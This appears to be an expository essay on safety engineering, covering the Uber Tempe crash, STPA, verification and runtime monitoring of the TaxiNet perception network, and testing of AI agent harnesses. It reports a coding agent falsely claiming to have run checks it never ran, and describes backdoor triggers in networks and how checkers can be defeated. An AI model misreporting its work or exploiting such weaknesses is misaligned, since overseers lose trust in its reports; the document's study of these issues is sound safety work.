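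The operator was supervising an automated system, a job that people are known to do badly. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing such a system's failures when those failures are rare. Improving the driving software could therefore make the operator less attentive. No test of the software alone would show this, nor would testing the operator alone for an hour on a closed course.

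Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division, and it rarely reviewed the video from the cameras pointed at its operators. In the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

Uber's software design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although the company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

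The death resulted from a combination of failures. The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, discarded her earlier positions when it did, and suppressed braking for one second. The car's factory braking system was disabled, and the operator was distracted. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and judging by the simulation, the factory braking system would have too. Removing only the one-second delay would not have prevented it.

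### Leveson's view of safety

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has argued for decades that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and managers. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, presents the theory in full, and Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, turn it into a procedure. They don't object to taking systems apart. They object to assuming that the results for the parts will add up, which requires four things to be true:

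1. The parts operate independently.
2. Each part behaves the same when engineers examine it alone as it does in the system.
3. There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
4. Engineers can study the interactions in pairs and combine the results.

The weights of an aircraft's parts meet these conditions, so engineers can add them up. The parts of Uber's test operation didn't meet them because they affected one another. For example, the operator's attention depended on how well the software drove, and the danger of suppressing the brakes depended on the operator and on Volvo's automatic braking system being disabled.

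Leveson and Thomas also distinguish safety from reliability, which is how consistently a part meets its requirements. In one of their examples, the Mars Polar Lander, the sensors and the landing software both behaved as designed. As expected, the sensitive touchdown sensors on the lander's legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software treated a signal as touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

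*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and gives four conditions for controlling a process safely: the controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it behaves. Uber's car could observe the street well enough, since it detected the woman in plenty of time. But its model of the street didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and its goal didn't include reducing the force of an unavoidable impact. The car could act, but Uber had capped and delayed its braking.

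Dobbe also adopts Leveson's principle that operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings. He cites the NTSB's findings on a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, which followed a similar pattern. Tesla had not designed its system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and the system let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The Tempe operator's choices still matter, but a company with 254 operators in one city should expect some of them to get bored.

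In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to current models. They treat a model's scores on tests of bias, safety or alignment as properties of one part, which are necessary but don't establish that a deployed system is safe. They argue that treating a large model as a single part doesn't remove the interactions, because the model combines many parts, inputs and human decisions. They also warn that incentives can crowd out safety work, citing Boeing's 737 MAX as one example. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem and told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Reusing Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5 was a similar mistake.

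In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that engineers can never achieve safety through a model's design alone, and he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. The Tempe crash only partly supports the first claim. The car would have been unsafe under that supervision no matter how good its perception was, but better perception would probably have saved the woman's life.

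### Analysing one command

The four steps of Leveson's hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), are to define the losses and hazards, draw the system as a set of control loops, find the commands that could be unsafe, and work out why a controller might give them. For Uber's car, the loss is a person's death, and the hazard is that the car fails to keep a safe distance from people and obstacles. Three controllers could operate the brakes: Uber's software, the operator and Volvo's system.

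Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the software's command to brake, they give:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not brake while a person is walking into the car's path |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The software brakes hard on a clear road with another car close behind |
| Given too early or too late | The software brakes a second after a collision becomes likely |
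| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software releases the brakes while the person is still in the way |

Each entry has to describe the real situation, not what the software has computed. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the model entry "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving". For Uber, the first row must therefore describe a person walking into the car's path, however the software has labelled her. The corresponding requirement is that the software must brake when a person is walking into the car's path. Uber's design broke this requirement because it made braking depend on a label that could be wrong.

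The last step is to look for causes. The software might fail to brake because it has mislabeled the person, discarded the person's earlier positions, or is waiting for the operator. The operator is also a controller, so the same analysis applies to her. She might fail to brake because she gets no warning that the software is withholding braking. Leveson and Thomas don't let an analyst drop an unsafe command from the list just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work. Uber therefore could not have crossed out the first row by citing the operator as a safeguard.

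The table also shows the aim of Uber's action suppression, which was to prevent the case in the second row. It did so by making the cases in the first and third rows more likely. STPA reveals this conflict but doesn't resolve it, because it considers the worst case and doesn't estimate how often anything happens. Someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

The table is also much easier to fill in after the crash. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, but they are promoting their own method. They describe the four types of unsafe command as provably complete, but an analyst using them could still fail to think of a woman pushing a bicycle. In 2025, Thomas's aims still included a way to check lists of causes for gaps and more guidance for beginners who get stuck.

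### Were these just missing requirements?

A defender of module-level work can reply that much of this was bad specification. Nobody required the prediction module to keep an object's history when its label changed, or to account for pedestrians crossing mid-block. Both requirements apply to a single module, and engineers can check them with unit tests. The Mars Polar Lander also fits this reply, since Leveson and Thomas themselves say that the software's requirements omitted the false signals. STPA's own output is largely a list of requirements for individual controllers.

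The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists several repairs Uber made to the software after the crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it treated crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians. Uber also removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a collision. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software, which labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show which repair made the difference.

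Some of Uber's repairs went beyond a single module. To keep Volvo's automatic braking system on, Uber had to move its radars to another frequency and agree with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Some requirements for a module also depend on how other modules behave. Whether the software should brake at once or wait depends on how often perception reports a hazard that isn't there, which tests of the braking code can't measure. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay before braking. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, and the car in Tempe had been going almost twice as fast.

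## A neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

Uber's engineers repaired their path-prediction module by changing a rule that somebody had written, but a neural network has no such rule to change. It multiplies and adds its inputs through many layers, using numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the outputs roughly match a set of labelled examples. Because no person chose the individual weights, nobody can explain what a particular weight is for.

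TaxiNet is a useful network to study because its job is narrow. Boeing developed it for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera picture, TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller uses those two numbers to decide whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. After the aircraft moves, the process repeats with a new picture.

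### Specification, review and coverage

Engineers can easily check TaxiNet's output against the aircraft's measured position, but its input is hard to specify. One image has 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers, and no document defines which combinations of them show a centre line two metres to the left, so Boeing could only supply examples. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that safety certification normally requires a complete and correct specification before a system operates, whereas AI systems tend to work in surroundings that nobody can fully specify.

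Reading the weights doesn't make up for this. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used a tool that searches a network for patterns that accompany its mistakes. One pattern consists of eight conditions on individual neurons (the small sums that make up each layer), for example that the 85th neuron of one layer outputs −0.998 or less. All eight held for 755 of 5,554 test images, and on every one TaxiNet was wrong by more than a metre or more than five degrees. The pattern is a useful warning sign, but a reviewer can't tell from the eight conditions what the 755 images have in common, whereas a reviewer of ordinary code can usually work out why a line is wrong.

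Line coverage doesn't help either, because every image runs all the code that does the multiplying. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A test set covers a neuron if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold, often zero. The standard 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered between 58 and 84 percent of the neurons in three networks, so testers could at least aim to cover the rest.

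Neuron coverage turned out to be a poor guide. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, found that 800 images of a single digit covered all of a network's neurons at a threshold of zero, as did 800 images of all ten digits. They also trained a network with a hidden trigger, a small white square in the corner of an image that makes the network answer "7". It classified 98.6 percent of ordinary images correctly, but only 10.4 percent of images with the square. Replacing a tenth of a clean test set with triggered images barely changed neuron coverage at any threshold, although accuracy fell from 98.5 to 89.6 percent. Some finer coverage measures did rise, including one that counts outputs above the range seen in training. An earlier paper, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*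 (2019), had reached the conclusion stated in its title.

In tests of a miniature version of TaxiNet, 7,386 simulated images left about a third of the neurons uncovered. This could mean that the tests are weak or that the network doesn't need those neurons, and the coverage figure doesn't show which.

Testers can find the white square once they know to look for it. But cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant a trigger that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find.

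### Assume-guarantee reasoning

If engineers can't establish what the network does on every image, they can ask what the rest of the system needs from it. This is the idea behind assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose module $M_1$ has property $P$ whenever its input satisfies an assumption $A$, and its neighbour $M_2$ always delivers input that satisfies $A$. Then the two together have property $P$. In the usual notation,

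$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P\rangle}$$

where "true" means that nothing needs to be assumed and $\parallel$ means that the modules run together. $A$ is the contract between them. Mobileye's driving rules have the same form, because they prevent collisions on the assumption that perception is accurate, and developers now write similar contracts for the code around language models.

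For the taxiing system, $M_1$ is the controller and the aircraft, $M_2$ is the camera and TaxiNet, and $P$ is the property that the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centre line and never points more than 35 degrees away from it. Engineers have well-established methods for proving the statement about $M_1$. The statement about $M_2$ is harder to prove because it has to hold for every image that a camera might take, in any weather.

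### From error rates to the chance of leaving the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues first replaced the guarantee about the network with a measurement. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing, sorted positions into five bands and headings into three, and counted how often it confused one with another. For headings, the result was:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
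|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet put 70 percent of headings and 62 percent of positions in the correct band. The researchers then built a model of the whole loop in which a random draw from tables of these results replaces the camera and the network. The program PRISM can calculate the probability of any outcome in such a model, regardless of the network's size.

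On its first move, an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight should keep going straight. But TaxiNet classifies its heading as "left" in 30 percent of images, and the controller then usually turns right to compensate. Summed over all the combinations, the probability is 0.61 that the aircraft goes straight, 0.27 that it turns right and 0.12 that it turns left. If it turns right, it ends up one band to the right and pointing right. On the next move, the controller brings it back with probability 0.76. With probability 0.20 it carries on into the outermost band, and with probability 0.04 it turns right again and exceeds the 35-degree limit.

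Carrying the published model forward in this way gives the following chances of failure:

| Moves | Left the taxiway | Turned too far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 9.6% | 17.5% |

After that, roughly 2 percent of the remaining runs fail at each move, and about half have failed by a little over 30 moves. The model is crude, with positions in bands 3.2 metres wide, so these figures are not predictions about a real aircraft. But unlike TaxiNet's accuracy scores, they can show that most individual mistakes are harmless because the next picture corrects them, and that the dangerous mistakes are consecutive ones.

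The same study then added a guard to the network, using patterns like the eight-condition one. If an image matches a pattern, the system discards it and takes another, up to ten times. About 82 percent of images pass the guard. Heading accuracy on those images is 76 percent, only six points higher than before, but in the model the chance of failure within ten moves drops from 17.5 to about 9 percent. The size of that drop could not have been calculated from the network's scores alone.

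### Mistakes that come in runs

All these figures depend on the assumption that errors in successive pictures are independent. The model draws a new error for each picture, and Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the test set is an independent sample from a fixed distribution of images. A real camera takes each picture from almost the same place and in almost the same light as the one before. If a shadow across the concrete makes TaxiNet misread the heading in one picture, TaxiNet will probably misread it in the next.

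The guard's retries are the clearest example. If the pictures are independent, the probability of ten rejections in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. If there is a smear on the lens, ten rejections in a row are almost as likely as a single rejection.

Light has a large effect on TaxiNet. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that the network put 91 percent of headings in the correct band in bright images but only 54 percent in dark ones. They built a separate model for each and computed the worst-case chance of failure over two stretches of 20 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9:

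| Lighting in the two stretches | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn at random at every step | 0.307 |

The last row is what the 2023 method would give, because pooling the images treats the lighting as if it could switch between day and night from one step to the next. The pooled estimate puts the risk at ten times its actual value on a bright afternoon and little more than half its actual value in the dark. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the later one records errors in position and heading jointly. The pooled result also depends on the proportion of dark images in Boeing's set, which is the same problem that arises with operational profiles.

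Watson and colleagues also wanted a bound for when nobody knows what order the conditions will come in. They look for a set of starting positions from which every kind of stretch fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ and leaves the surviving runs inside the same set. If such a set exists, $k$ stretches in any order fail with probability at most

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k$$

For bright light alone they could prove this with $\epsilon = 0.01$, so ten stretches fail at most 9.6 percent of the time. For bright and dark in any order they needed $\epsilon = 0.306$, which allows up to a 52 percent chance of failure after two stretches. The rule is sound but of little use for a network this bad in the dark. Watson and colleagues advise taking their absolute figures "with a grain of salt". The errors within each stretch are still assumed to be independent, so a shadow that lasts five steps is as much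 of a problem as before.

### The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues), the second study from 2023, does not use probabilities. It allows the network to make any error and uses an algorithm to work out exactly which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft safe. These sequences define the weakest assumption about the network that is enough to guarantee safety, so any network that violates it can cause a failure.

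The researchers first confirmed that the system is safe if perception is perfect, so any remaining danger must come from the network. The algorithm then combines the controller and the aircraft, marks every failure, and works backwards to find the estimates that lead to failure. With three position bands, the controller and aircraft have 99 combined states, but the assumption has only 7. With 101 bands, they have 92,709 combined states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes about 80 seconds on a laptop.

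The assumption also yields a requirement for single images, which engineers can use as a unit test. Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right. To be safe it must turn left, and three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do that:

- right-hand band, pointing right (the truth)
- right-hand band, pointing straight
- centre band, pointing right

The last two are wrong but harmless, so a test that accepted only the exact truth would reject some networks unnecessarily. If the camera and TaxiNet met every requirement of this kind on every image, the aircraft could never fail in the model. At its measured error rates, TaxiNet meets this one on about 74 percent of images. The premise about $M_2$ is therefore false, so the rule gives no guarantee.

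For this reason Păsăreanu and colleagues propose checking the assumption while the system runs. A monitor follows the sequence of estimates through the seven states and stops the aircraft if the next estimate would break the assumption. A check with PRISM confirmed that the monitored system never fails in the model. However, the probability that the monitor has stopped the aircraft approaches 1 on long runs, although it rises more slowly for a more accurate network. In the five-band model above, such a monitor would stop the aircraft in the 17.5 percent of runs that otherwise fail within ten moves. Stopping is acceptable on a taxiway, at least if no other aircraft is coming up behind, but not during a landing.

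The guarantee holds no matter how bad the network is, but it depends entirely on the model of the aircraft. The monitor receives only TaxiNet's estimates, and it distinguishes dangerous ones from harmless ones by tracking the aircraft through dead reckoning. Each of its seven states corresponds to one combination of position and heading. The estimates determine the controller's commands, and in the model the commands determine exactly how the aircraft moves, so the monitor can calculate where the aircraft must be from a known starting point. If the model were exact, the system could taxi without a camera. The camera is needed because the model leaves out gusts of wind, worn tyres and other disturbances, and after one of those the monitor's calculated position is wrong too.

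### Replacing the camera with a model of it

Another line of research tries to prove properties of the real network using a simplified model of the camera. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a small second network to generate the image a camera would take from a given position under given conditions, such as light level. A verifier can then follow the whole loop through both networks and calculate bounds on where the vehicle can end up. The conditions may change in any way within their limits from step to step, so the proof needs no assumption about successive errors.

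Their network produced better images for an aircraft taxiing down a runway than earlier stand-ins had, but they ran the full verification on a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the car's possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For a greyscale camera, they used a stand-in from earlier work. The best previous method had left 38 percent of the cells undecided, while the new method decided all of them in 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. It found that 6,536 cells are safe and 3,464 contain at least one start from which the car fails. For a colour camera, they used their own stand-in and had decided more than 80 percent of the cells after 550 hours.

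This is progress on a problem that looked hopeless for networks with images as input. But there is a trade-off between accuracy and provability. The perception network that came with the colour version took too much computing to verify fully, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler one. In ten hours of computing, their method verified 120 cells with the simple network and 10 with the original, though the original's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

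The proofs also apply only to the stand-in. Akinwande and colleagues trained it on simulated images and write that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces. An engineer who uses the result no longer relies on an unproved claim about the perception network, but does rely on one about the stand-in's images. The new claim may well be easier to test, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) tries to test such modelling assumptions by measuring how well they hold.

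### Better modules, worse systems

In ordinary software, contracts also let engineers improve one module without changing the others. This is often not possible with learned modules. Suppose TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's position as one metre too far to the left, and a technician had adjusted the controller to compensate, so that the aircraft followed the centre line. The controller now steers for a reading of one metre left. If someone then corrects the network, the aircraft will taxi one metre to the left of the line.

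Readjusting the controller would solve that. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that readjustment isn't always enough. Their system finds cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. One module estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images and therefore how far away it is. Other modules use that estimate to detect objects. They replaced the disparity module with a better one and then retrained the detectors from scratch to work with it:

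| | Old disparity module | New disparity module |
|---|---|---|
| Average disparity error (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Car detection score (higher is better) | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Pedestrian detection score (higher is better) | 34.42 | 27.64 |

A second design of detector also got worse at finding cars, from 33.64 to 32.78, while its pedestrian score hardly changed.

Splitting the error by distance shows why. Within 20 metres, the new module reduced the error from 1.32 to 1.21, but beyond that the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2. Most of the cars were far away, where a small error in disparity also matters more because depth is a constant divided by disparity. The unit test correctly measured the module's average error, but the car detector needed accuracy at long range.

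The pedestrian result had a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new module was better, so detection should have improved. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and this seems to have impaired what it learned about near ones. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector on near pedestrians only, the new disparity module raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. Improving detection therefore required changing the detector's training as well as the disparity module.

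Changes that each pass their own test can also interact. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that proposes improvements to itself and tests each one before accepting it. In one run it accepted a batch of seven changes that were each safe alone. Together they reversed the balance between its two kinds of error. It then recognised 94 percent of real images but only 72 percent of fakes, and ten further rounds didn't repair the damage.

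### Trusting a small checker instead

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for trusting a simpler system that monitors the network instead of trying to certify the network itself. They would treat every learned module as an untrusted black box and have a separate checker guard it while it runs. Where possible, the checker should be conventional software, which engineers can certify because they know exactly how it works.

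This is a good plan when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a short program can check a timetable for clashes, however the timetable was made. Perception is harder to check because the correct answer depends on where the aircraft actually is. To detect that TaxiNet has misjudged the position, a checker needs its own source of information about it. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI and that the guard may therefore need AI as well.

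The taxiing studies contain three checkers, each with a different source of information. The third is a shield from *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which trained its own perception network using a simulated setup with the same aim as Boeing's system. The shield turns the network's output into a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and permits only commands that are safe for every position in the set.

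| Checker | Source of information | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the neurons | Past images on which TaxiNet was wrong | A new kind of mistake |
| Monitor of the estimates | A model of how the aircraft moves | An aircraft that moves differently |
| Shield with sets of positions | Its own network's errors on images from the simulated setup | Images unlike those |

All three checkers are small compared with the network they monitor, and engineers can prove properties of the last two. But the proofs cover only what a checker does with the information it receives, so they don't rule out any of the weaknesses in the right-hand column.

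The first checker missed most of TaxiNet's heading errors. Before Păsăreanu and colleagues added it, TaxiNet put 3,333 of the 11,108 images in the wrong heading band. The checker rejected 1,143 of those, about a third. It also rejected 840 images that TaxiNet had put in the correct heading band, although TaxiNet may have been wrong about the position in some of them. After a false alarm on a taxiway, the system can take another photograph, whereas a false alarm in Uber's cars would have meant sudden braking in traffic.

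If the checker is also a neural network, it may make the same mistakes as TaxiNet. A network trained on the same images would probably struggle in the same darkness, so engineers couldn't confidently multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both would fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby want any AI-based checker to differ from the system it monitors and to be provably more reliable. To prove that, engineers would have to test a learned perception module thoroughly enough to trust it, which the checker was supposed to make unnecessary. A satellite receiver or a cable buried under the centre line would be a better choice, because neither depends on light.

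*MedForge-RSI* treats the verifier as part of the attack surface of a system that modifies itself, since any change that exploits a flaw in the verifier will be accepted. It recommends verifiers that are redundant, externally checked and simple enough to audit. With only seven states, the taxiing monitor is simple enough for an engineer to review in an afternoon. The model of the aircraft behind it would take longer to review, and checking it would require tests with a real aircraft on a taxiway.

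## How developers test the code around a language model

An AI agent has far more ordinary code around its neural network than the taxiing monitor does. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. The harness is the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompt, interprets its reply, runs the tools, keeps the history and decides whether to call the model again. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines ten popular open-source agents, which range from about 13,000 to 851,000 lines of code.

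Developers mainly test the harness, with a test double in place of the model, because they can set everything around it, including the model's reply, the files and the clock, and can usually say exactly what the result should be. When they test the model alone, they can set the prompt and perhaps the seed, but they seldom know the one correct output. All ten projects test the harness extensively with test doubles.

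### One tool call with a stand-in for the model

Suppose the shop replaces its refund program with an agent. This is the part of the harness that handles one reply from the model:

```
def run_turn(messages):
    reply = model(messages)
    results = []
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        tool = TOOLS[call.name]
        args = json.loads(call.arguments)
        results.append(tool(**args))
    return reply.text, results
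```

In real use, `messages` holds the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's words. In the test, a test double replaces the model and returns a fixed reply containing one tool call to `pay_refund`, with the arguments as the text `{"order": "A17", "amount": 40}`. A second double replaces the payment tool and records how the harness calls it. The harness finds `pay_refund` in its table of tools, converts the text into an order number and an amount, and calls the tool. The test passes if the second double recorded exactly one call, for order A17 and $40.

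This test runs every line and both branches of the loop, so line and branch coverage are 100 percent. It costs nothing to run and gives the same result every time. If a developer later breaks the argument conversion, the test will fail within milliseconds.

A real model can send many other replies. It might name a tool that isn't in the table or leave a bracket out of the arguments, and either mistake crashes the function. It might request the same refund twice, and the shop would pay twice. It might also write "I have refunded your $40" without requesting a refund, and the harness will pass that message on to the customer. A tester can write a double for each of these replies, but has to think of the reply first.

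### What the double removes

Chen and colleagues looked for bugs that appear only when a harness mishandles a particular model reply. They collected 32,373 issues from the public trackers of two finished agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They read the 3,037 issues that had enough discussion to analyse and found 255 such bugs, about one in twelve.

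| What the user saw | Codex | Gemini-CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 |
| Crash | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 |
| Error message in place of a reply | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Endless retries | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Odd replies from the model caused many of the crashes. In one LangChain case, a user connected a small model that answered "Assistant, how can I help you today?" The framework couldn't parse this reply and stopped with an error. The report drew 81 comments, more than any other in the collection. A test double written by LangChain's developers would have replied in the format their parser accepts.

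Wrong results with no warning are more worrying, and the table probably understates them, since a bug tracker contains only failures that somebody noticed. In one Codex case, the agent replied that it had started the program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness log contained no such calls. Only someone who compared the reply with the log could tell that the checks had never happened.

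Tests with a double also leave out the effect of long histories on the model. In another Codex case, the agent had edited several files of a Java project when the harness shortened the conversation to save space. The shortened version left out the edits, so the agent drew up a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. A double can't fail in this way, because it returns its next scripted reply whether the harness has kept, shortened or lost the history.

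The same is true of instructions and tool descriptions. A real model chooses a tool based on the descriptions in its prompt, but a double's output doesn't depend on the prompt. A developer could delete the shop's refund policy and every tool description from `messages`, and the test above would still pass. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) therefore calls for test doubles that also imitate how tool descriptions affect an agent's reasoning. This is hard to do, because a double that did it well would have to behave much like the model.

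Tests that replace the model with a double also miss changes in the model itself. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, give the invented example of a smart-home agent that turns on the lights when someone says "It's too dark to read." After an unannounced model update, it sometimes asks whether to turn on the reading lamp instead. That response is also reasonable, but it leaves the lights off. A test with a double would still pass, because the double would keep giving the old response.

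### Tests on recorded traces

Developers can compromise by using the real model for only part of a test. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. The harness records a trace of each conversation turn, with an entry for every significant operation, such as reading memory, calling the model or using a tool. An automated test then checks the trace.

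One of their agents helps drivers. In a test of booking winter tyres, a test double replaces the model at the start of the conversation, where the agent offers to diagnose the car and reports that everything is fine. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres next Monday. The test checks that the agent looked up the available appointments and booked the right one. It doesn't check the wording of the agent's answer, which makes the test oracle much simpler. The same check works in German or Chinese, because the correct tool call is the same in every language.

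A trace can also show the order of an agent's steps. Another of their agents looks for the causes of cloud outages, and its test checks that the agent reads the system's architecture before the error logs. Many Amazon services produce similar error messages, so an agent that starts with the logs may identify the wrong service as the cause.

In chip designers' terms, the scripted opening is a control point and the trace is a set of test points. Both are valuable, but what the checks catch depends on how their author writes them. The published tests check only that a trace includes the expected calls, so an agent that updated a customer's phone number and then cancelled the customer's next appointment would pass the phone-number test. The tyre test requires the booking to give its reason as "install winter tires", so an equally good booking for "winter tire installation" would presumably fail.

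Kohl and colleagues warn that developers who replace every neighbouring module with a test double learn little about how the modules fit together. They run cheap tests of single modules first, then tests of interactions, and whole conversations only if everything else passes. They acknowledge having only qualitative evidence that this saves money. The driver agent's tests ran all but one of its 136 code statements, but the choice of which appointment to book comes from the model rather than from any of those statements.

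### Ten harnesses and their test suites

Xiong and colleagues measured how well developers test the code that handles a model's replies. A program traced each reply through the harness and marked every statement that depended on it, directly or indirectly. In `run_turn`, those statements are the loop, the three lines inside it and the `return`. In the ten agents, such code made up 22 percent of the lines but 32 percent of the branches, because much of it makes decisions.

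The researchers then ran each project's own tests and planted faults in the marked code. On average, the tests executed 44 percent of the marked lines and detected 34 percent of the planted faults. The projects varied enormously:

| Agent | Marked lines that tests executed | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| RD-Agent | 5% | 4% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 4% |
| Aider | 54% | 35% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 53% |
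| Roo Code | 68% | 61% |
| Kimi Code | 93% | 71% |

Aider and OpenClaw have nearly the same test coverage, but OpenClaw's tests caught far more of the planted faults. Overall, about 38 percent of the faults were in code that no test ran, and about 26 percent were in code that tests ran without detecting them. Even Kimi Code's tests missed more than a quarter of the faults.

These figures describe the automated tests in each project's public repository. A mutation score of 4 percent means that if a developer breaks this part of RD-Agent, the tests will seldom detect it. The score doesn't show that RD-Agent usually fails, because developers may also have tested their agents by hand or on benchmarks.

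The researchers sampled 700 decision points in the marked code and found that tests had tried every outcome of only 26 percent of them. The share was 38 percent for decisions about tool calls, 18 percent for recovering from errors, and 14 percent for coordinating several agents. Tool calls have a fixed format, so a tester can easily write a valid one and vary it, but to reach the code that recovers from an error, a tester has to reconstruct everything that led up to the error.

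Kimi Code did better because its developers had built reusable stand-ins. Their fake models produce replies with all the required fields in a valid order, and small local servers imitate the provider's service. OpenClaw also has many stand-ins, but its developers built them case by case. Xiong and colleagues describe the rules that a good stand-in must follow as contracts, the same idea that engineers applied to the taxiing aircraft. For example, every tool result must correspond to the call that produced it. A Gemini-CLI session in Chen and colleagues' collection permanently stopped working after the number of results no longer matched the number of calls.

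### Generating tests from contracts

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, a tool that writes more tests of this kind. It finds marked code that no test has run and prompts a language model to write a test that reaches it. The prompt includes general rules for following the harness's contracts. The model can also request the definition of any class or function, for example to see which fields a valid tool call must have. HarnessTester runs the test, and the model revises it. In two hours per project, this raised coverage of the marked lines by an average of 26 percentage points.

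To test whether the new tests find real bugs, the researchers collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and that no existing test had exposed. They told each test generator which function or class contained the bug, but not what was wrong. They counted a bug as found if the new test failed on the old code, passed on the repaired code, and was confirmed on inspection to have exposed the same bug. HarnessTester found 43 bugs, but only 15 without its support for contracts. The best general-purpose generators found 2.

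The comparison is strong evidence that realistic doubles matter. It is much weaker evidence that generated tests are sufficient, because HarnessTester missed 207 of the 250 bugs even though it was given information about where to look. It also raised seven false alarms. In one, the generated test left a required field out of a tool call and failed because the harness didn't handle the omission, which it was never guaranteed to do. An unrealistic double can therefore hide a fault or make working code appear broken.

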